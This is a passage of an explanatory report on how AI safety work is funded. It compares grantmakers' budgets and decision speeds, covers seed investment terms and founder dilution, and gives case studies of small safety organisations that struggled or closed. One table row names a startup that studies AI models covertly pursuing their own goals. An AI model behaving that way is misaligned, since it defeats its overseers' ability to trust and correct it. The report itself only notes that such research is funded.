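Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, but it also runs funds. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Its published total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. At that pace, it would direct about $350 million in 2026, though a few very large gifts could easily distort this projection. When a grant depends on an outside donor, a founder has to convince both Longview and the donor, so the wait includes the donor's decision time as well as Longview's.

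The UK government's AI Security Institute also funds this work. It runs the Alignment Project, which supports research into making AI systems behave as intended. Partners such as OpenAI, Microsoft and AISTOF have helped bring the project's budget to £27 million. The first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 initial grantees, so at most 7.5% of applications had succeeded by then. Dividing the entire budget among those 60 would give an average of £450,000 each, but the real average is probably lower because the institute expects to fund more projects.

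Some private funders tell applicants when to expect a decision. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Applicants could expect a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight, so those who applied on the last day, 23 October, should have a decision by 18 December.

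### The funders compared

The budgets below are for 2026 unless the table gives another period, and several are estimates. A dash means the funder's practice is unclear.

| Funder | Budget for AI safety | Grant size | Decision time | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Mostly $200,000 to $200 million | "Rapid" for Tailwind; 12 days and six weeks in two prominent cases | PBCs, but more slowly |
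| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | $14–28 million | About $390,000 on average in 2025 | Target of 19–23 weeks after the deadline; actual time unclear | Yes, by grant or investment |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants | — | — | Any time of year; payment usually within a month of approval | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million in the first round, for all causes | Any | Target of two months after the deadline; 12 weeks at most in the first round | Yes, though some funders give only to charitable work |
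| Long-Term Future Fund | Perhaps $3 million, a rough outside estimate | $5,000–200,000 | Possible delays in 2026 | — |
| Manifund regranting | $2–5 million sought | $2,500–190,000 in typical early examples | Can be days | Backs startups through a separate incubator, Surplus |
| AISTOF | About $10 million | — | Fast, with no stated target | — |
| BlueDot Impact | About $4 million | Small | Fast, with no stated target | — |
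| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million at the pace of early 2026 | — | Depends partly on the donor | — |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £27 million in total | At most £450,000 on average | — | — |
| Astralis Foundation | About $10 million for one call | $100,000–2 million | Target of eight weeks | — |

A new organisation that needs $50,000 next month has a realistic chance of getting it from a regrantor, a speculator or BlueDot. One that needs $1 million has fewer options, and the quickest of them depend on getting to speak to the right grantmaker.

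### Staff time and fear of harm

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. In 2025 it listed 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million, an average of nearly $1.8 million each. (This category is somewhat wider than the one behind the $351 million figure above.) Committing $1 billion at that average would take about 565 grants. Larger grants let the funder commit more money with the same staff time, but they also make a $100,000 project look like a poor use of a grantmaker's week.

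Lightcone estimates that a new evaluator will spend 60 to 80 hours on their first round, even though its platform is designed to reduce the work of evaluation. It estimates that funders need about 50 hours if they choose projects themselves, or about 10 if they only decide which evaluators to trust. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, or $20,000 for every $1 million. This may bring more people into grantmaking, but it also rewards evaluators for attracting money, whether or not they direct it well.

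Some of those hours go on checking that a project will not do harm. Grantmakers may be blamed for years if they fund a disaster, but they rarely hear again about a good project they turned down. Coefficient Giving asked applicants to its governance call to identify the main ways their projects could backfire, and assessed how well they understood those risks. Lightcone adds that applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves, so evaluators cannot take applications at face value. An outside expert or a former colleague may give a more accurate picture, but asking them takes time.

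Requiring fewer approvals lets a funder decide faster but gives it fewer chances to catch mistakes. Coefficient Giving has not published evidence on whether its quicker decisions are worse. Finding out would take years, because most of its large grants are less than a year old.

### Funder chicken

Funders also wait for one another to give first, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". According to Lightcone Commons, donors prefer to give last because if somebody else pays for a project they both like, they can spend their own money on something that only they care about. Investors, by contrast, want to be first into a good company because early money buys a larger share.

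Suppose a project costs $400,000, and two funders each think it is worth as much as $600,000 of their other grants. If they split the cost, each gains $400,000. If only one pays, that funder gains $200,000 and the other gains $600,000. If neither pays, neither gains anything. Each funder would rather pay alone than lose the project, but would most like the other to pay the full cost.

If they decide separately and each offers to pay with probability p, offering and waiting are equally attractive when:

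400p + 200(1 − p) = 600p, so p = ½

The chance that both hold back is then ½ × ½, so a project that either funder would have funded alone gets no money a quarter of the time, at least until they reconsider. Real funders can avoid some of these failures by talking to each other, but the conversations take time, and they delayed Austin's projects by weeks to months.

Lightcone Commons tries to settle how much each funder pays by having funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. For example, one funder might have $4 million and be willing to give a project up to $200,000, while another has $1 million and is willing to give up to $300,000. The first funder pays $160,000 of the first $200,000 and the second pays $40,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $100,000 alone, for a total of $140,000.

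The rule saves a negotiation, but funders can still gain by hiding their enthusiasm. If the larger funder claimed no interest in the project, the smaller one would have to pay the whole $300,000. Such a claim might be embarrassing, since funders can normally see each other's priorities on the platform, but nobody can prove it false. The rule also does nothing about funders who stay off the platform.

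SFF uses matching pledges to discourage other donors from waiting for Tallinn to give first. He might promise two dollars for every dollar that others give, up to $200,000. If they give $100,000, the organisation receives $300,000 in total, so they gain nothing by waiting. The drawback for a new organisation is that it must find those other donors before it receives any of the pledged money.

### Gifts that depend on AI share prices

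Many funders are preparing for much more money. Berger forecast $40 billion a year in new American giving if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public, which hewrote was four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends each year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that the figure is a modelled projection, not a commitment.

Half of his condition has now been met. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Five per cent of the company was worth $75 billion at the listing valuation.

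Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety, or when. If, for example, 2% of the $75 billion went to AI safety over five years, it would add $300 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. If Anthropic's share price fell 80%, the same 2% would add only $60 million a year.

Employees of AI companies may fund projects sooner than institutions do. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at leading AI companies and had good judgement but little cash. Now that some of them can sell shares, it wants them to fund part of their own regranting budgets. It has already tried this with Leo Gao, who announced a programme of $10,000 grants on the day he sent Manifund the idea and soon made ten. Such donors could act very quickly if they find time to choose projects alongside demanding jobs.

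The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. AI safety is only one of these, so safety groups cannot apply for the whole budget. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism. The foundation's wealth rises and falls with the value of OpenAI.

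In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who co-wrote *Don't default to nonprofit*, asks how badly a crash would hurt the field. He considers a fall of about 80% in the value or revenue of the leading AI companies within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, put the chance at 10%, though that person would have guessed higher. At 10%, the expected loss on a gift of AI shares is only 8% (10% × 80%).

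That average does not reflect the main danger, which is that many donors would lose money at the same time. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a fall in AI valuations could reduce what SFF, Coefficient Giving and a group of Anthropic employees can give, all at once, to an organisation that relies on the three of them. Becoming a company would not necessarily help, because investors in AI startups would probably invest less too.

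Another of Chen's commenters thought this might be acceptable, since safety funding matters less if AI progress stalls. That is plausible if share prices fall because the technology disappoints. But competition or a government crackdown on one company could also lower prices, and AI might then keep advancing while safety budgets shrink.

The organisations most at risk would be those that had expanded expecting money that never came. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, but has a three-year grant to pay for it. A founder who takes a Tailwind pre-seed grant at the start of 2027 will need new money between that autumn and the middle of 2028, within the two years that worry Chen.

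## How seed investors decide and what they ask in return

Luthien found grants too slow, and Austin expects investors to decide faster than donors. The most detailed evidence on investors' speed is ten years old and only partly supports that expectation. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. The average deal took 83 days to close, or 73 days at firms that invest only in seed and early-stage companies.

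Seventy-three days is a little over ten weeks, about half the time the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round was due to take. But Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant in six weeks, and Astralis promised decisions within eight. The comparison is slightly unfair to investors because their figure includes the time until both sides sign the legal documents, while the grantmakers' figures stop at the decision.

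Investment firms specialising in software and IT closed deals in 59 days on average, and investors in California took 65. A software company in San Francisco could therefore have expected a shorter wait than most. Investors have since become much keener on AI, which may have shortened the wait further. The survey also over-represents successful investment firms, because response rates were highest among graduates of three leading business schools and a selective training programme. It excludes angel investors, who invest their own money and often provide a startup's first funding.

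### One quick yes and a whole round

Early-stage firms spent an average of 81 hours of those ten weeks checking a company, or about eight hours a week, and called eight references. They had few numbers to check, and almost a third did not forecast a company's cash flows at all. Firms that judged their companies against projections said only 26% of the companies met them. Just over half of firms ranked the team as the most important factor, and 48% said they often invested on gut feeling. Firms occasionally offer terms before any formal checks, to get ahead of rivals.

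But most founders who meet an investor get no offer. For every investment it made, the average early-stage firm considered 119 companies, met the managers of 34, discussed 11 among its partners and investigated about five, so it funded less than 1% of the companies it considered. This rate is not comparable with that of the UK's Alignment Project, which had funded up to 7.5% of its applicants, because the 119 include companies that never asked the firm for money. Only 12% of early-stage deals began with an approach from the company's management. Most came through people the investor already knew or from the investor's own search, so a founder without contacts is at a disadvantage here too.

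These figures give a rough idea of how long a whole round takes. Early-stage firms made 1.5 offers for every deal they closed, since some founders chose a rival, so the average number of first meetings per offer was:

34 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 23

A founder who holds five first meetings a week would need four or five weeks to meet 23 investors. If the last investor makes the offer and takes ten more weeks to close, the search lasts about 15 weeks. Searches vary widely around the average, since an outstanding team may have several offers in its first week and a weak one may never get any.

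The first investor may also pay for only part of the round. SafeWorld, which tests the safety of robots, named 12 investment firms and funds, along with a number of individuals, in its $12.2 million seed round. SAFEs make it easier to raise money from several investors, because a founder can take each one's money as soon as they sign and keep pitching to the others. In a priced round, the main investors usually agree on terms first and sign together.

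It is too early to say what share of safety startups go on to raise a Series A, the large priced round that usually follows the seed. Most are very young, and some of the investors who specialise in them are nearly as new.

### Investors who look for safety companies

The Safe AI Fund makes small, early investments, usually before a seed round. The funding directory Granted lists rolling applications and a portfolio of more than 25 companies, which at $100,000 each comes to at least $2.5 million. Ralston holds weekly office hours with founders and helps them find customers and raise seed money. According to McKay, he also coaches them on applying to Y Combinator, so an investment from his fund may be most useful as a way to get larger ones.

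Juniper Ventures backs companies in "AI assurance". MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, says in *Juniper Ventures* that this covers audits and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), but also energy, hardware and insurance. Some of these areas have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. NFX's *Nick Fitz* lists one Juniper partner's usual investment as $500,000, within a range of $100,000 to $1.5 million. Juniper launched its first fund in 2024. Its second received $2.5 million from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. Apollo was one of the second fund's first three investments.

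Other safety investors also make grants. Mike McCormick founded Halcyon Futures in 2023 and calls it both a nonprofit and a venture capital firm. The Delphi Podcast describes it as "nonprofit first, fund second". In Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, McCormick says the organisation helped founders launch more than 20 organisations in two years and then raise over $300 million, though some of them might have raised that money without Halcyon.

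Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit that also buys shares. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, and its past investments include two early rounds at Anthropic, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. In a job advertisement, Macroscopic said its team of 14 would put up to $100 million in a year into grants and investments, covering animal welfare as well as AI.

Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, typically invests between $100,000 and $10 million in a company, according to Hopohopo's *Metaplanet Overview*. Angels Partners reports that Metaplanet's money comes from a single source, with no outside investors. The firm also funds non-commercial research that could reduce the danger from AI. Juniper only invests, while the Safe AI Fund mainly invests, but UK AISI lists the Safe AI Fund and Halcyon among the backers of the Alignment Project's grants.

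Founders who cannot yet tell whether their work will sell may benefit from talking to someone who can offer either a grant or an investment. But these investors add less variety to the field's funding than one might expect from their number. Tallinn's fortune funds both Metaplanet and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a founder who takes money from both still depends heavily on one person. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round and Macroscopic invested in it, so both may be exposed to the crash that worries Chen. 50Y, which backed Elicit and Apollo, is another option.

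Accelerators offer a shorter route to a first investment. Seldon Lab, where Luthien took part, has close ties to Juniper because Seldon's founder, Esben Kran, is also a Juniper partner. *Build the Future of AI Safety* advertised a San Francisco accelerator offering safety startups $500,000 to $1 million each, office space and introductions to AI developers. That accelerator's first group was by invitation only. Surplus, a three-month programme for software startups that Manifund and Mox run, raised $1.5 million for its first group in 2026. It interviewed 20 founders and began sending acceptances about a month after it launched. But founders who miss an accelerator's deadline may have to wait months for the next group, as they would with a grant round.

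### What recent rounds paid for

Seed and pre-seed rounds in 2026 ranged from a couple of million dollars to $70 million, and "safety" meant very different things.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Round | Amount | What it works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | January | Seed | Undisclosed | AI models that covertly pursue their own goals |
| Asymmetric Security | January | Pre-seed | €3.6 million | Cybersecurity |
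| SafeWorld | October | Seed | $12.2 million | Robots that could injure people |
| &Truth | October | Seed | $70 million | Proofs that software is correct |
| Sequent | November | Pre-seed | $2.2 million | Proofs that software follows its safety rules |

SafeWorld does ordinary product safety work. Its customers are testing robots for factories and warehouses, and would have good reason to do so even if nobody worried about losing control of advanced AI. Tech.eu (2026) lists Halcyon's investment arm as a backer of Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity company, but having a safety-minded investor does not by itself make the company's work relevant to catastrophic risk.

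Sequent is a London software firm, unrelated to the nonprofit that became Resolution. Dina (2026), in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*, reports that Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, accidentally introduced a flaw into a programming language for cryptocurrency in 2021. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million. Sequent's product uses AI to search for a proof that a program obeys a rule, such as never letting a user withdraw more than their balance. A separate checker that doesn't use AI then confirms every step of the proof. The company's first paying customer is Curve, one of the exchanges that lost money in the attack.

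For now, Sequent mostly protects people's deposits. Cooper argues that proofs will also help banks and governments withstand AI-powered attacks, which is closer to what safety donors care about. Metaplanet, which co-led the round with Frachtis, may have invested partly for that reason.

&Truth, a public benefit corporation, has a similar aim and raised 32 times as much, although it had announced no product or customer. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* quotes the company's description of its backers, without names, as "formative AI safety and venture capital leaders". Its founders include a Stanford professor who leads a well-known proof tool, so the round is a poor guide to what an unknown team could raise. Of the five companies, Apollo has the most direct connection to catastrophic risk.

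New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market reports, counts $626 million of investment in AI safety companies in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026 (*What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, 2026). The 2025 total is about a third of 1% of the $190 billion that Mawby and Landes give for all venture investment in AI that year.

Three companies received 82% of the 2026 money. One of them, LMArena, which is best known for ranking chatbots by asking people which answer they prefer, raised $150 million. Very little went to new companies. Three startups raised their first rounds, for a combined $41 million, and one of those rounds was $34 million. The count leaves out investments below $300,000 and rounds of undisclosed size, including most of the Safe AI Fund's investments and Apollo's seed round. The figures are therefore better evidence of investors' enthusiasm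 for a few established companies than of how easily a safety startup can raise its first million.

### How founders' ownership shrinks

Each round leaves the founders with a smaller percentage of the company. Goez, in *Evaluating a Post-Money SAFE for Your B2B AI Startup*, advises founders to add up the percentages they have already promised before accepting another SAFE. Suppose they raise $1 million on SAFEs with a $10 million post-money cap, which gives those investors 10%. They then sell 20% of the company for $3 million in a seed round and set aside 10% for staff. Twenty per cent is the average stake that early-stage firms told Gompers and colleagues they aim for. Finally, the founders sell another 20% for $12 million in a Series A and add 5% for staff. Their share is then:

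90% × 70% × 75% = 47.25%

| Owner | SAFEs only | After the seed round | After the Series A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 90% | 63% | 47.25% |
| SAFE investors | 10% | 7% | 5.25% |
| Staff | 0% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Seed investors | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| Series A investors | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Earlier investors often have the right to buy more shares in later rounds so that their percentage does not fall. If the seed investors used this right to stay at 20%, and the Series A investors still got their 20%, the founders would end up with 43%.

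Founders may still be better off with a smaller share. The Series A values the company at $60 million, so their 47.25% is worth $28 million on paper, and the company has had $16 million to spend on its work.

The founders would receive less than their percentage if the company sold for a disappointing price, however. Investors usually have a liquidation preference, which lets them choose between taking their money back first and taking their percentage of the price. In a $25 million sale, every investor in this example would take their money back, a total of $16 million. The founders would get about $7.1 million of the remaining $9 million, instead of the $11.8 million they would get if the full price were divided by percentage. If the price were $16 million or less, they would get nothing.

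### What investors control

The investors in the survey were least willing to compromise on the right to buy into later rounds, followed by the liquidation preference. They were also fairly inflexible about board control and anti-dilution protection, which gives them extra shares if the company later raises money at a lower price.

Board seats matter because directors can replace the chief executive. If a board has two founders, two investors and one independent director, the independent director decides whenever the founders and investors disagree. Founders often lose the top job as a company grows. Gompers and colleagues cite earlier research finding that only about a third of venture-funded companies still had a founder as chief executive when they went public.

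Investors in a priced round commonly get a veto over selling the company, issuing new kinds of shares and changing the charter. A veto over charter changes can protect a mission already written there, but it makes new safeguards harder to add.

Investors often also insist on vesting, under which founders lose some of their shares if they leave early. A founder who resigned over a safety dispute two years into a typical four-year schedule could lose half their shares. Vesting therefore makes it expensive to resign on principle when a public resignation might be most useful.

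In return, investors offer more than money. Most of the venture capitalists in the survey spoke to a new company at least once a week. Early-stage venture firms said they introduced 81% of their companies to other investors and 69% to customers. This help could be particularly valuable to researchers who have never sold anything, though the figures come from investors, not founders.

### Why a fund needs very large successes

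Most venture funds last about ten years, so investors need their companies to be sold or listed on a stock exchange within that time. They also need a few companies to become very large, because many of the others will return little. Pebblebed, a general seed investor, makes about 20 investments per fund, usually of $2–5 million each. At $3 million each, those investments would total $60 million. Early-stage firms in the survey told their own investors to expect a return of 3.8 times on average, which for this fund would be $228 million, ignoring fees.

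The firms reported that 24% of their past investments had lost money, 19% had returned one to two times the original sum, 12% five to ten times, and 9% more than ten times. The remaining 36% therefore returned two to five times. If the fund's 20 companies follow this pattern, and we assume that the losing investments return nothing and the others, apart from the best two, return the middle of their range, the first 18 companies bring in $136.5 million. The best two then have to return about $46 million each, or 15 times the investment.

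In the earlier example, a seed investor's 20% stake falls to 15% after the Series A. Two more rounds that each sell 20% of the company would reduce it to 9.6%. Each of the two best companies would therefore have to sell for about $480 million to pay the fund $46 million.

That may be optimistic for a seed fund. The reported returns come from firms at every stage, and the sample leans towards successful ones. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 companies return nothing, six return the fund's money and three return five times as much. The last company then has to provide $165 million:

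$165 million ÷ 9.6% ≈ $1.7 billion

An offer that would delight the founders may therefore do little for the fund. If a buyer offered $50 million soon after the seed round, the founders would receive $31.5 million. The fund would get $10 million, which is more than three times its investment but only about 4% of what it needs. For both the founders and the fund, a 6% chance of a $1.7 billion sale would be worth as much on average as accepting the offer. But the founders have no other company to fall back on if the gamble fails, whereas the fund has 19. The safety work might also end in the 94% of cases where it fails.

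Some safety-minded investors are under less pressure to take that gamble. Metaplanet describes itself as "evergreen", meaning it has no fixed date for returning money, and Macroscopic has no owners waiting for profits. Either could hold on to a small, useful company for decades. But a startup that needs a Series A will probably have to raise much of it from ordinary funds, whose partners will ask how large the company can become.

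That is a hard question for a company that tests only the most advanced models. If buyers paid ten times annual revenue, a $1.7 billion sale would require revenue of $170 million a year. If its only customers were five AI developers, it would have to charge them an average of $34 million a year each.

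## What waiting for money does to a new organisation

A new organisation goes on paying salaries while it waits for a funder's answer. If it has money for R months and the funder takes D months to decide, the founders have to apply by month:

R − D

A new organisation with a 12-month grant has to apply for its next one after six months if the funder takes six months to decide. By then it has at most six months of results to show, and probably less, because hiring takes up some of that time. If the funder decides in two months, the organisation can wait until month 10. A company with 18 months of money from a seed round can wait 14.5 months before looking for new investors, if finding them and closing a deal takes about 15 weeks.

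| Money in hand | Time to raise more | Latest start | Latest start if the first attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month grant | 6 months | Month 6 | The first day |
| 12-month grant | 2 months | Month 10 | Month 8 |
| 18-month grant | 6 months | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| 18-month grant | 2 months | Month 16 | Month 14 |
| 18-month seed round | 3.5 months | Month 14.5 | Month 11 |

Slow decisions on one-year grants give founders a reason to become a company. But much of the company's advantage comes from raising 18 months of money at once, and an 18-month grant from a funder that decides in two months does slightly better than the seed round. Founders also have to subtract any wait for payment.

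A refusal does the most damage when decisions are slow. Suppose an organisation has six months left on its grant, and each funder it approaches has a 50% chance of saying yes. It has time for one application if decisions take six months and three if they take two, which raises its chance of getting a grant from 50% to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). Founders can apply to several funders at once, but funders may share the same doubts or wait for one another. Investors say no far more often, but a founder can meet several in a week, so the 15 weeks already allow for about 22 refusals.

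Early deadlines may also change what an organisation works on. Most of the researchers who raised the subject in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* thought short grants endangered long-term research, though one thought the pressure made people work harder. They were talking about grants of a couple of years or more, and a safety group with six months to produce something has a stronger reason to pick a project that will look good quickly.

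### Staff who leave before the money comes

The best evidence on delay comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funds a laboratory for four or five years at a time. Scientists typically apply for renewal one or two years before the money ends, but some successful renewals still arrive late. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) compared laboratories that waited more than 30 days for their renewed grant with others whose money arrived on time. Both groups won their renewals, so the comparison separates the effect of delay from the effect of refusal.

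Laboratories with only one main grant spent about half as much as the others over 16 months, starting three months before the old grant expired. In the worst month they spent 96% less. Most of the drop came from paying fewer staff. Laboratories with several main grants kept their spending steady.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax records to follow laboratory staff. A funding gap made people in single-grant laboratories 3 percentage points more likely to stop working in the US, an increase of about 40%. Roughly half of those who stopped seem to have left the country. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests the damage happens early. One scientist told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had taken another job by the time the money came.

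The NIH did not choose the late grants at random, and AI safety groups differ from university laboratories. Universities protected their professors, whose careers did not suffer. The founders of a small nonprofit have no employer to protect them, and their staff can often find better-paid work at an AI company. A delay might therefore make a safety group lose its staff even faster, though the people who left would probably suffer less.

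AI Safety Camp, which helps people try out safety research, froze a year's worth of salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had to leave. A commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* blamed that group's closure entirely on lack of money and said a later grant could not easily revive it, because unpaid people leave.

### Coordinal Research

In early 2025, two of the Catalyze teams, Lyra Research and Jacques Thibodeau's company, joined to form Coordinal Research. Lyra's founder, Ronak Mehta, had left a job as a machine learning engineer the previous autumn. He and Thibodeau wanted safety researchers to be able to describe an experiment in ordinary language and have AI agents write the code, run it and report the results.

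The founders spent much of the first half of 2025 applying for grants, including from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA, a British government research agency, but received none. Meanwhile they lived on savings and paid for their own computing. In their Manifund appeal, they set goals for three months and were confident of persuading larger funders in that time. Mehta found that grant cycles took about six months, with no contact in between. On those figures R − D is −3, so to get a decision within the three months, they would have had to apply three months before the money from the appeal arrived.

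In April, a funder who had turned down both founders during Catalyze agreed to fund Coordinal after Mehta spent three hours on one email. Including smaller sums from other people, Coordinal raised $125,000.

The founders still had to choose a structure. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, which one of them wrote at about this time, describes two months of moving towards a nonprofit while still wondering whether a company could bring more money into the field. Mehta eventually got tired of the question and registered a Delaware C-corporation in a day. Like Luthien's founders, he was frustrated by how long grants took. He also expected to need much more money later, and thought he might be able to raise it quickly only through a company.

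Mehta then told the donors that Coordinal had signed a most-favoured-nation SAFE covering all the money they had given through Manifund. If the company ever paid out, Manifund would return the proceeds to the donors' charitable giving accounts. Coordinal's first investment was therefore charitable money. Becoming a company had spared the founders some indecision but had not yet attracted an ordinary investor.

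The founders, Mehta and Thibodeau, joined an accelerator in September 2025 and began developing software to oversee AI agents. Mehta found that safety startups had to give up much of their original purpose to attract strong investment. Investors mostly wanted security middleware, which sits between a business and the AI models it uses. In October the founders stopped working together and had to unwind the company they owned equally. Mehta found another co-founder in November, opened talks with Coefficient Giving in December, and parted from the new co-founder in late January 2026.

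Mehta then made a last attempt to prove the idea. On RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, his system's average score, excluding outliers, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. A score of 1 matches the reference solution. But a friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it. Mehta was exhausted and decided to stop unless somebody funded him. He had asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million for a year, to pay for three engineers, contractors, a part-time operations chief and $250,000 of computing. In April it declined, citing too little research experience.

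Coordinal lost months of work and savings while waiting for funding, and the delay helped push it into a legal form that did not suit what its founders wanted to build. Coordinal also had other problems. Its product was unfinished, and Mehta was trying to be an organiser, a researcher and an infrastructure engineer at once. AI companies were releasing similar tools faster than he could, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made one of his early systems redundant.

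### Whether a small grant can do harm

Mehta came to suspect that a grant too small for the work can be worse than no grant, because it keeps founders trying without letting them succeed. More than half of Coordinal's $125,000 would go to computing and contractors, leaving less than $62,500 for two people over six months, or at most about $5,200 a month each. Mehta was spending roughly $5,000 of his savings a month, and estimated that his unpaid work would have earned nearly $1 million a year in industry.

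His own results partly contradict him. Coordinal had raised $125,000, which was too little to build a platform, but the RE-Bench experiment that produced his best evidence cost about $30,000. It used an AI model from May 2025, so he could have done much of the work that summer, and he regrets that he didn't. By spring 2026, newer models matched or beat his scores.

Research on small companies points the same way. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied grants from the US Department of Energy. The department ranked the applicants in each competition, so she could compare companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. In an earlier version of the paper (Howell, 2014), a $150,000 grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Most of the effect came within two years. The grants also increased revenue and survival, and had the largest effect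 on companies that were short of cash.

Larger follow-on grants of $1 million had almost no measurable effect, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. But nearly 40% of first-stage winners, many of whom had already found investors, never applied for the second stage. The larger grants therefore went to a weaker group, so the result does not show that small grants are better in general.

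These were energy companies, and four in five winners still raised no venture capital. A company's survival also doesn't help its founder if the company never achieves anything, which was Mehta's worry. Still, the average effect is strong evidence against the claim that small grants generally do harm. Timaeus also began with a similar sum, but needed it only for a few months of research. A small grant seems most useful when it pays for one result that could persuade the next funder. Spending it on part of a platform seems most dangerous.

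### When the answer is no

Arkose, a nonprofit, tried to interest experienced machine learning researchers in AI safety by talking to them one at a time. It held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of money. Arkose reported that 78% of the people who answered its question said the call had sped up their involvement. Only 52% answered, so that is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone it spoke to. They answered immediately after the call, so the figure is a better measure of enthusiasm than of career changes.

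In its last year, Arkose applied to all the major funders of this kind of work. Several said it was close to their standard but did not meet it. In a final appeal, Arkose asked for $200,000, which with its remaining money would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. That is $250 to $667 of new money per call, which is cheap if even a few of the researchers change direction.

Arkose's director said funders gave very little feedback, and often none. She guessed that they might fear putting senior researchers off the subject. Arkose had also changed directors after little more than six months of calls, but there is no evidence that this influenced anyone. The team had little money left and no explanation to work from, so it chose to close instead of redesigning its programme.

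By contrast, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for mandatory safety audits, at first found it easier to raise money than to hire. It began in 2023 with money from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a programme designed to make grants quickly. In 2024, several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call. Jason Green-Lowe, its director, estimated that he needed one hour to raise a year's salary and 80 hours to fill the position. He hired as fast as he could, and the team reached ten people in January 2025.

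Funding then fell by more than half. By May, CAIP had $150,000 and was spending $133,000 a month, so it could last about five weeks. Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund. Some preferred other projects, some had lost faith in politics, and some had heard doubts about CAIP from others.

Delay made the refusals worse. CAIP still hoped for a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but did not expect payment before September or October. Keeping the team together from June to the end of September would have cost $532,000. Green-Lowe saw no way to shrink the team, because two lobbyists already had to cover all of Congress and needed the others' support. CAIP told readers in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down.

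CAIP had also made mistakes. It hired some people whose skills did not match their jobs, and two founding members left early after disagreements about direction. Green-Lowe thought CAIP's poor reputation was undeserved. A commenter on *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* wrote that, as they understood it, several funders who readily disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered CAIP and found real reasons to decline. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reputation was deserved, because the funders have not published their reasons.

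A general shortage of money does not explain either closure. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, an established research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in the same year. Coordinal could at least become a company, which Woods accepts as a last resort in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*. Investors would probably not have bought shares in an organisation that offered free career calls or lobbied for stricter laws.

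### A company that ran out of reasons to continue

AISafety.com began as a company and failed for reasons that had little to do with grants. Its founder, Søren Elverlin, planned to automate office work with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and to study where the model's judgement differed from people's. He put in $55,000 of his own money and took no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund added $50,000, although he had estimated a 60% chance of failure in his application.

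Elverlin found a customer, which paid $1,300 a month for a trial project and was pleased with the result. But the trial produced none of the data he wanted for research. The customer's own automation department then started a rival project, and the buyer put off a decision for a month before he concluded that he had lost. Microsoft was also about to add similar features to Office. Tests with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3's odd decisions came from limited ability and revealed nothing deeper about how such models reason.

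*Retrospective* describes how Elverlin gave up on the business after 18 months. He had done too much of the work himself, and he had wanted to keep the company quiet to avoid speeding up AI, which made it harder to find customers and money. He had a customer but did not get the rapid feedback that Carol N and Austin expect from a market. A reader suggested that he could have first sorted the customer's emails by hand to find out whether anyone would pay, and he agreed that this might have let him fail sooner. AISafety.com is now a directory of AI safety resources, funded by about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

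### Whether the grants of 2026 would have helped

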